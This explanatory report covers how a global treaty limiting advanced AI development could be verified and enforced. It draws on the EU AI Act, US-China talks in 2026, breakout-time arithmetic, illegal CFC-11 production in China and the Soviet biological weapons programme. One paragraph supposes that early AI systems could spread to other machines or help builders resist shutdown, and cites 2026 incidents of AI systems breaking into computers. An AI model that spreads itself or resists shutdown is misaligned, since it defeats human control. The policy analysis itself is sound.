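# Enforcing a global law on AI developers: detecting violations and responding in time

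## What enforcing a global AI law requires

A global law on advanced AI would be a treaty in which states agree to limit how companies, laboratories and government agencies develop the most powerful AI systems. Proposals range from a duty to declare large training runs to a halt on all work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Supporters of such limits fear that developers could lose control of a superintelligent system, or that whoever built one first would gain an advantage that nobody else could undo.

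Any such law would need verification and enforcement. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping its commitments. Enforcement covers whatever others do to prevent, stop or punish a violation, from diplomatic pressure to force. Governments have tried to do both under agreements on ozone-destroying chemicals, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, with mixed results. Officials enforcing an AI law would have much less time to act. If they close an illegal chemical plant some years late, they still prevent its future emissions, but if they find a forbidden AI system after its builder has finished and copied it, there may be nothing left to prevent. Monitoring provides "information, not a warning" when it catches a training run this late, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements.

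### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and an AI company cannot sign one. Each state that ratifies the treaty therefore passes a national law that makes the treaty's limits binding on everyone in its territory and sets penalties for violations. A national agency enforces that law by licensing large computing sites or training runs, inspecting them and prosecuting offenders. If any of this fails, the state is accountable to the other parties to the treaty.

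The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to forbid people on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state itself to do, including by passing criminal laws. Under the general international law of state responsibility, a private company's offence does not automatically count as an offence by its government. The government is responsible for its own conduct, such as failing to pass the required law or ignoring what its inspectors told it, and it cannot use a gap in its domestic law as an excuse.

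Daley applies the same chain to AI by imagining an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare these records with inventories of chips and ask for access to a site when the two did not match. The two countries would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

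The choice of inspectors changes when a treaty has more than two parties. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members relied on an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. They favour a new, purpose-built inspectorate for AI, because hundreds of states cannot easily coordinate inspections of one another and a violator finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. Their figures describe how negotiators designed the treaties, not how often each kind of inspector detected violations.

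States that stay outside the treaty are a weak point in enforcement, because they have no obligations to its members and a developer could move there. Even Daley's two-country agreement would need cooperation from other states that host the relevant chips and cloud services.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the clearest working example of binding law on AI developers. Part of it governs general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie chatbots and coding agents. The Act applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. The EU has two advantages that a worldwide treaty would lack at the start. Its regulations bind companies directly, without a separate law in each member state, and its member states have already accepted a common court whose rulings bind them.

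All providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has such a risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

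The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Officials can demand documents, evaluate a model themselves, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine these providers until August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

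The EU AI Act would have large gaps if it were used to stop dangerous systems from being built. It does not cover AI built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it exempts most research and development before a model reaches the market. It does not require a licence to begin training. A company that trained a powerful model in secret outside Europe and never offered it there would fall outside the Act. Even if a model is withdrawn from the market, the developer still has it. These limits are reasonable for the Act, which is largely a product safety law, but a treaty against dangerous development would have to cover training itself.

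### From detection to action

Enforcement takes four steps: detecting a possible violation, judging whether it is one, deciding on a response, and acting. Different people usually handle each step, and a failure at any step is enough to let the violator complete the violation.

Suppose a satellite image shows an unexplained power line running to a warehouse. A state can detect such signs through national technical means, meaning its own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, without permission from the state it observes. Inspectors or informants can also supply such clues. Analysts then have to judge whether the warehouse holds AI chips, how many, and whether their use breaks the law. Governments decide whether to negotiate, impose sanctions, or do something more drastic, and each option has drawbacks for them too. Finally, someone has to cut off the supplies, close the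 site or seize the chips.

Judging whether the law has been broken takes technical analysis, but it also depends on a political decision about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some doubt would have remained with either number, and no instrument could settle how much was acceptable. The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

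The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *After Detection – What?*, a January 1961 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that negotiators gave too much attention to whether they could detect violations and too little to what would happen next. Good detection will not deter a government from cheating if it expects no consequences for being caught. A violator can therefore succeed either by hiding or by making sure that the other side does not respond.

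Iklé doubted that governments, especially democracies, would find it easy to respond to a violation. The injured government might have to spend heavily on arms, risk a war, or admit to its voters that its own treaty had failed. Ambiguous evidence gives it a reason to wait, and international outrage may fade after a few weeks. Between the world wars, for example, the British and French governments knew that Germany was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles and did not stop it. The response also has to leave the violator worse off than before the violation, because a violator that risks only a return to where it started loses little by trying.

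This argument applies especially to AI. Much of the technical work on AI agreements concerns better ways to count chips and check training runs. This work can shorten the first step and part of the second, but it cannot make a government willing to act.

### The detection-and-response window

The four steps have to fit inside a fixed span, the detection-and-response window. It runs from the start of a violation to the point at which nobody can stop or undo it. Its length is the breakout time, a term from nuclear practice, where it usually means the time needed to make enough material for one bomb. For AI it means the time a violator needs, from the start of the violation, to reach a system or an advantage that others cannot stop. Enforcement can succeed only if

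time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

where the time to decide includes both judging the evidence and choosing a response.

In an invented example, a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from inspectors and foreign intelligence services, runs for 9 months before anyone notices it. Governments then take 4 months to agree on what they have found and what to do, and 3 months to shut the project down. The total is 16 months, which leaves 8 months to spare if breakout takes 24 months but is 4 months too long if it takes 12. The table adds two attempts to stop the project before breakout in the 12-month case.

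| Invented case (months) | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Breakout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow breakout | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 24 | 8 to spare |
| Fast breakout | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 12 | 4 too late |
| Fast breakout, response twice as quick | 9 | 2 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 12 | 0.5 too late |
| Fast breakout, earlier detection | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 12 | 1 to spare |

Governments cannot easily make up for late detection. If 9 of the 12 months pass before anyone notices the project, governments that work twice as fast still miss the deadline. Early detection is not enough either, because a year of argument would use up the whole window even if inspectors found the project on its first day.

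Breakout time can also shrink while a treaty is in force. Daley points out that more efficient algorithms increase the capability a given amount of compute can produce. If a hidden cluster needs 24 months for a forbidden training run, and researchers then find a method that needs half the compute, the same cluster could finish in about 12 months. The violator would move from the first row of the table to the second without adding any chips. Enforcers also would not know exactly how much time they had left to respond, because they would know when they found the project but would have to estimate when it began.

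Several proposals would shorten one of the terms. Daley proposes chips that report on their use during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties fixed in advance. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would begin the response earlier. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, he suggests that the two countries agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI or an unusual jump in the use of compute. Specified work would slow or pause when the signs appeared, before anyone had built the dangerous system.

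The inequality rests on the assumption that the systems a violator builds before breakout are weak enough for others to stop, so officials could still switch off the computers, seize the chips and delete the copies. If an early system could spread to other machines or help its builder resist a shutdown, officials would have less time to respond than the planners had calculated. The incidents of 2026, in which AI systems broke into real computers, bear directly on this assumption.

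### Why compliance is hard to secure

A country could gain a great deal by cheating. Wagman observes that restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. A country that slowed its laboratories while its rival carried on in secret could fall behind in what may be the century's most important technology. Daley adds that the problem is worst if a lead in AI turns out to last. A country that expected a permanent advantage would have little reason to warn its rivals.

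The more a violator stands to gain, the higher the chance of being stopped must be to deter it. Let *p* be the chance that others stop the violator in time, *G* its gain if it succeeds, and *L* its loss if it fails. On average, the violator comes out ahead if *p* is less than *G* / (*G* + *L*). When gain and loss are equal, a 50% chance of failure removes the incentive. When the gain is a hundred times the loss, the chance of failure has to exceed 99%. Real governments do not calculate this precisely, and a state that also feared losing control of its own system would value success less. Still, penalties that deter ordinary smuggling or pollution may be far too small to deter violations of an AI law.

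AI is also dual-use, meaning that the same equipment can serve permitted and forbidden purposes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast it with the nerve agent sarin, which they say has no civilian use. A chemical inspector can check whether sarin is present. A cluster of AI chips can train a medical model one week and a tool for cyberattacks the next, so an AI inspector has to decide whether a capability is dangerous, which takes more judgment. People who can do this are expensive. The researchers estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while inspection rules that the chemical weapons treaty introduced in 1997 still largely hold.

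#### Inspection and secrecy

A state needs enough access to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. The danger is greatest where forbidden and permitted work share a building.

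To check that a training run on a large AI cluster stayed under a limit, Daley explains, an inspector might want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The same information would also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a company runs its most valuable process. Software that is good at detecting forbidden training is also good at extracting these other details, and a rival could store the data and analyse it years later with better tools.

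Daley expects the result to be a vicious circle. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty at home cite this doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. If Daley is right, a better monitoring device can make an agreement less likely.

Past treaties suggest that negotiators can sometimes get around this problem by choosing carefully what inspectors see. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years. They watched the trucks leaving the factory to confirm that none carried a banned missile, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Trained models are harder to monitor this way because they are files, which can leave a site without a large vehicle. Daley therefore suggests using cryptography,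 so that chips could prove that a run stayed within the rules without disclosing its contents. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks. Daley acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether the approach would hold up against the intelligence service of a major power.

#### Courts and vetoes

When a company breaks a national law, a court can compel it to appear and the police can carry out the judgment. No court or police force has equivalent power over states. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, in general or in a particular treaty. An AI treaty could include a clause accepting the court's jurisdiction, but a state that objected to the clause could refuse to join.

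A judgment also needs someone to enforce it. The United Nations Charter gives that role to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto these measures. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States then vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, both hold a veto, so the Council could not act against either of them or against a state that one of them chose to protect.

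Political protection matters well before a vote. Some treaties let any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have historically not used this right when a great power backed the suspect. They propose that unusual patterns in the use of compute should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help detect violations and open inquiries, but governments would still have to decide whether to impose sanctions or use force, outside the Council if necessary.

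### Diplomacy in late 2026

No binding treaty limits the development of advanced AI. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Three summits between the United States and China in 2026 have produced a dialogue, a planned channel for reporting incidents and some general statements.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping first agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Shortly before their next summit, in Washington in September, Trump ruled out anything more ambitious, saying that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

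The Washington summit nevertheless had a concrete outcome, which both governments put in writing. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, establishes in its seventh item an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The same item records an agreement to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), matches the Chinese text on these points but calls the technology "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, not only for systems beyond human ability. The White House says both leaders adopted the term, but the Chinese text uses only "AI".

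Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A working channel could shorten the time to detect an accident if the country where it happened chose to report it. A government running a covert project would have no reason to report it. The agreement also leaves open who would judge a report and what would follow. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' backing "produces a channel rather than a process" unless the two governments have agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step.

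After the third summit, held in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention such an agreement. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control.

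A day later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account does not mention this either. Even if both sides keep to it, the understanding concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit what developers may train.

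American officials have spoken against the kind of institution a global law would need. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

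## Illegal CFC-11 production under the Montreal Protocol

From about 2012, private firms in China secretly made CFC-11, an industrial gas that governments had agreed to phase out because it destroys ozone. Scientists noticed the extra gas in the atmosphere, journalists and campaigners found factories that used it, and the Chinese government cracked down. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to their earlier level. National authorities eventually enforced the treaty against private companies, but more than five years passed before anyone published strong evidence of a violation.

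### The ban and the treaty's tools

CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, is a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) that manufacturers used as a refrigerant and to expand polyurethane foam for insulation. The gas drifts into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks it apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet rays. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, and natural processes remove only 2% of it each year, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

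The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every state has now joined, committed its parties to phasing out CFCs. Rich countries had to stop making them by 1996 and developing countries, including China, by 2010, with small exemptions.

Each government reports every year how much of each controlled substance its country has made, imported and exported. The Implementation Committee, which has ten parties as members, reviews cases in which a country has missed its targets. It usually recommends a plan for returning to compliance, often with outside help. The parties can also issue a warning or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

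Poorer states can draw on the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million in funding for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. China received money from the fund for its phase-out.

The treaty also bars members from trading CFCs with countries outside it and from importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A company gains little by moving its factory outside the treaty, because it cannot sell the output back to members. A country outside the treaty can avoid these restrictions by showing that it obeys the treaty's limits anyway.

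This pressure to join grows with the number of members. In an invented example, a country saves $100 million a year by ignoring the ban but loses $20 million in trade for every 10% of the world market that belongs to members. It does better by joining once members make up more than half the market. If the fund offered it $40 million a year to join, that threshold would fall to 30%.

These tools gave governments reasons to join and comply, but they could not detect a factory whose owners hid it from their own government. The committee works largely from official figures, which put global CFC-11 production since 2006 at almost zero.

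### How scientists noticed the gas

Scientists can calculate worldwide emissions of CFC-11 without inspecting any factory. They measure how much is in the air and estimate how much the atmosphere destroys each year:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the air

After production ends, CFC-11 should come only from old foam and equipment, and emissions should shrink as these run out. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported measurements from remote stations that did not fit this expectation. The concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

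The slower fall in CFC-11 could mean more emissions or less destruction in the stratosphere, so the team looked for evidence to distinguish them. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%, which suggested a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases each autumn, when winds bring air from eastern Asia. It had not done so before 2013.

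Old foam was an unlikely source. It would have had to release CFC-11 at twice the rate of fifteen years earlier, and demolishing old buildings should raise emissions only slowly. The team concluded that someone was making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

The researchers estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25% above the average for 2002 to 2012. Changes in air circulation may account for as much as half of this figure, but the researchers' simulations could not reproduce the measurements without some increase in emissions. The doubt about circulation also slowed the researchers down. Members of the team had discussed the problem at two conferences in 2016, in talks whose titles left open whether atmospheric changes were responsible. They submitted the paper in November 2017, and it appeared in May 2018.

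### Finding the source

The search for factories then took only weeks. In June 2018, New York Times reporters followed documents, advertisements and interviews to the industrial town of Xingfu (*In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China*). By June 25, the newspaper and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had pointed to eight Chinese factories (UN Environment, 2018).

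The EIA's investigators contacted 25 foam makers and suppliers through online trading platforms. Of the 21 that replied, 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, and their managers described the practice as common in the industry, according to EIA's *Blowing It* (2018). Laboratories later found CFC-11 in foam samples from three companies.

The group estimated that China was emitting 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a year, enough to explain most of the global rise. It based this estimate on market data and statements from a small number of companies, so the figure is much less certain than the evidence that many firms were using the gas.

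Air monitoring provided an independent check on the source of the emissions. Measurements in Hawaii are too far from Asia to locate a source precisely, so *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. It traced polluted air back to its origin using weather data and computer models. Emissions from eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus about 3,000 tonnes.

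Emissions from eastern China accounted for 40% to 60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions. Nobody has located the source of the rest, partly because many regions have no monitoring station close enough. In November 2026, the parties discussed adding stations but could not agree on the arrangements, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

Some Chinese experts doubted even the share traced to eastern China. Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, argued in Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) that 7,000 tonnes of emissions implied the illegal use of tens of thousands of tonnes, more than the foam market could absorb. His objection depends on how much of the gas escapes during manufacture. If a tenth does, factories would have needed about 70,000 tonnes a year, which is more than China's production quota for the main legal alternative. Industry estimates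 of these losses are considerably higher, and suggest production of perhaps two to four times the emissions, or 14,000 to 28,000 tonnes.

### China's response

Foam makers broke the ban mainly to save money. "Of course, we chose the cheaper foam agent," one factory owner told the *Times* (quoted in Gidman, 2018, *'Environment Crime' May Have Just Been Traced to One Nation*). The risk of punishment was also low. Between 2010 and mid-2018 the authorities uncovered 14 cases involving CFC-11 and destroyed 84 tonnes of it, according to China Daily. One Shandong company alone had made 1,102 tonnes in the year to October 2012, Caixin reported, and the case was discovered only in 2015.

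China's environment ministry sent inspectors across the country after the 2018 findings. China described the campaign to the other parties in *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Officials demolished two secret factories in July 2018. One stood behind a seafood-processing workshop in Liaoning province and held 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. The other was in an idle plant in Henan and held 29.9 tonnes of finished CFC-11. Officials found another 13 tonnes at a third site, also in Henan, which they destroyed in May 2019.

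These seizures were tiny compared with emissions of thousands of tonnes a year. Inspectors visited 1,172 companies in 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, then about $200,000. Some companies may have known that inspectors were coming. Staff at a Hebei factory told the EIA that they received tips about government inspections and hid their materials.

Meanwhile, Chinese government spokespeople disputed the scale of the violation. In May 2019 a ministry spokesman said earlier investigations had found no large-scale illegal use. The other parties did not punish China. At their meeting in November 2018 they asked the treaty's secretariat to consider how to deal with illegal production and to consult the Multilateral Fund. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* interpreted this request as opening the way to financial penalties.

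From June 2019 the ministry also monitored the production of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Only 16 Chinese companies produced it, as a by-product of other chemicals. Officials working in two-week shifts monitored their plants every day, and the ministry ordered the companies to install meters to track their output. Watching 16 known plants is far easier than searching for workshops hidden in villages. The monitoring began too late to explain most of the fall in emissions, but it made CFC-11 production harder to restart.

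Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 average. Eastern China accounted for around 60% of the decline (range 30% to 90%). Scientists published these results in February 2021 and attributed the decline mainly to stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere. But emissions of two related chemicals had fallen one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Some of the improvement may therefore have begun before the violation became public.

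### The timeline and the damage

| Date | Event | Years since the start of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Global emissions begin to rise | 0 |
| 2016 | Scientists discuss the anomaly at conferences | about 3 |
| May 2018 | Scientists publish evidence of new production | 5.4 |
| June–July 2018 | Investigators name factories and officials make the first raids | 5.5 |
| May 2019 | Scientists trace about half the increase to eastern China | 6.4 |
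| 2019 | Emissions return to their earlier level | 6 to 7 |
| February 2021 | Scientists publish measurements of the fall | 8.1 |

Detecting the illegal production took longer than stopping it. Chinese officials raided factories about two months after the first paper on the emissions, which had returned to their earlier level by the end of the following year.

An extra 13,000 tonnes a year for six years would come to 78,000 tonnes. The real excess was probably larger, because emissions from old foam should have been falling over the same period. Estimates that account for this decline run from 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes for 2012 to 2019. The violation therefore added the equivalent of four to fifteen months of global emissions at their late-1980s peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year. Another 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes may be in new foam, from which it will leak for decades.

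In its *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the treaty's scientific panel estimated that the illegal production would delay ozone recovery by up to three years over the poles and by about one year in the global average. The panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic and around 2040 across most of the world. If emissions had stayed at their raised level, the Antarctic recovery could have been delayed by well over a decade. The panel could not determine whether all the unexpected emissions had ended.

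### Why a slow response was enough, and whether it would be for AI

The harm from CFC-11 built up gradually, with each further year of illegal production adding roughly another year's worth of damage. There was no point after which the violators could not be stopped, so the concept of breakout time did not apply. Some breaches of an AI law would be similar, such as a company failing to declare a training run that turned out to be harmless. A project to build superintelligence would be different, because its last few months could matter more than all the earlier ones. If breakout took one or two years, five years of undetected work would be far too long.

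CFC-11 production can also be detected from far away. Much of the gas escapes during manufacture and the rest leaks out later. It spreads around the world, so scientists in Hawaii could detect a violation in China without anyone's permission. AI training releases no comparable substance. Large data centres leave physical traces, including heavy electricity use, but these do not show what the chips are computing.

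Even a clear signal does not guarantee action. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the same treaty controls, escapes mostly during the manufacture of another chemical. Governments' reports and industrial data implied emissions of 2,200 tonnes in 2019, but atmospheric measurements indicated about 17,200, according to the 2022 assessment. The parties were still discussing the gap in November 2026, when they encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

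Foam makers could switch to legal chemicals at a modest extra cost, so the government could enforce the ban without destroying the industry. AI companies would be in a similar position if they could still sell less powerful systems that met most of their customers' needs. But a company or government that wanted a decisive advantage over its rivals would have no legal substitute for the banned systems.

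China's government had little reason to protect the violators, which were small firms in a low-value trade. They undercut law-abiding manufacturers and embarrassed a state that had taken money to end production. Ten legal chemical producers set up a fund that offered informers up to 500,000 yuan. A government might be equally willing to act against an AI company that had deceived it. But it would have strong reasons to shield a project that it ran or expected to benefit from, and it could cite scientific uncertainty to dispute the evidence, as Chinese officials did even while they were raiding factories.

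Two of the methods could carry over to AI more easily. Advanced AI chips come from a few manufacturers, so officials could track them at the source, as they did with carbon tetrachloride. Members of an AI treaty could also refuse to sell chips and cloud services to countries outside it, or to buy AI services from them. This could give a country that depends on imported chips a strong reason to join. It would have less effect on a country that makes its own, and a government that expected to gain a permanent lead in AI might accept the loss of trade.

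## The Soviet biological weapons programme

Unlike the factories that made CFC-11, which broke their own country's law, the Soviet biological weapons programme was run by a government that had helped write the treaty it was violating, the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and expanded its secret programme over the following years. Western governments only suspected the violation until a senior scientist defected in 1989 and gave them good evidence. Even then, they could not get the military laboratories opened.

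| Date | Event | What Western governments had |
|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | The treaty takes effect, with the Soviet Union already in breach | Little evidence |
| April 1979 | Anthrax leaks from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk | Suspicion, but no proof |
| October 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik defects | A credible witness |
| January 1991 | British and American experts visit four institutes | Partial access |
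| 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin admits the programme, and Ken Alibek defects | An official admission |
| 1993–94 | The experts visit four civilian sites | No access to military sites |
| April 1996 | The last diplomatic letter goes unanswered | No remedy |

### A treaty without inspectors

The convention prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents for hostile purposes. It took effect on March 26, 1975, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept its official records, according to ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, so a visitor who finds anthrax has not necessarily found a violation.

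Britain's original draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site checks and a ban on research. American and Soviet negotiators removed both (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*), so the treaty has no inspectorate. Under Article VI, a state that finds a breach may complain to the Security Council and submit its evidence (United Nations, 2004). The Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation that followed, and no state filed such a complaint against it.

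In October 2022, Russia became the first country to use Article VI, accusing Ukraine and the United States of breaking the convention in Ukrainian laboratories. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) treats the charge as part of a long disinformation campaign. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed inquiry. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, and the other ten Security Council members abstained.

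### Weapons work in civilian institutes

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. About two years later, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the decision partly to scientists who wanted money for genetic engineering, where the country lagged. They told the leadership that the new techniques could produce deadlier germs and that the Americans were already working on them.

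Many Soviet officials believed that the American programme had not ended. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief by sending false messages through a double agent, until other parts of the US government found out in 1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the messages did not affect the decision. American openness did not help much. When a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

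In 1973 the government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that developed weapons. It had about forty research and production sites. Roughly half its staff developed new weapons and the rest worked on cures and antidotes, according to *Biological Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The whole programme, including military and agricultural institutes, employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

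At least seven or eight of the plants were on standby for war. They could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. Outsiders looking for a violation would therefore have had to recognise what idle equipment was for, as well as find stockpiles. Zilinskas explains that secrecy was tighter than for nuclear weapons because the programme was illegal, and few officials were cleared to know about it.

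### The Sverdlovsk leak

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people. At least 66 people died. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell local health authorities what had happened, although the information might have saved lives. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records, and officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

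Reports of the outbreak reached the Western press early in 1980. American agencies believed that the victims had inhaled spores from the laboratory, but they could not examine the patients or the site. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the official version in the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

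Meselson's team reached the city only in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak without the missing records, using a government list of the dead, drawn up to compensate families, as well as gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives.

The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the week of the leak. The mapped locations of sixty were within a strip about four kilometres long running south from Compound 19. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in six villages, the most distant 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction for most of April 2 but rarely during the rest of the month. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military classes beside the laboratory, and those classes began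 on the morning of April 2.

This evidence ruled out the meat story and identified the laboratory as the source. The researchers estimated that it had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, but they could not establish what the staff had been doing with them. Officials at the laboratory said they had been improving a vaccine, which the convention allows. Fifteen years after the leak, there was conclusive proof that it had happened, but this did not by itself prove that there was a weapons programme.

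### Defectors and failed inspections

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. According to FAS, he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Both countries already had a good deal of intelligence pointing to a violation. But Kelly (2002), a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits that followed, wrote in *The Trilateral Agreement* that it took Pasechnik's account to get their leaders' attention.

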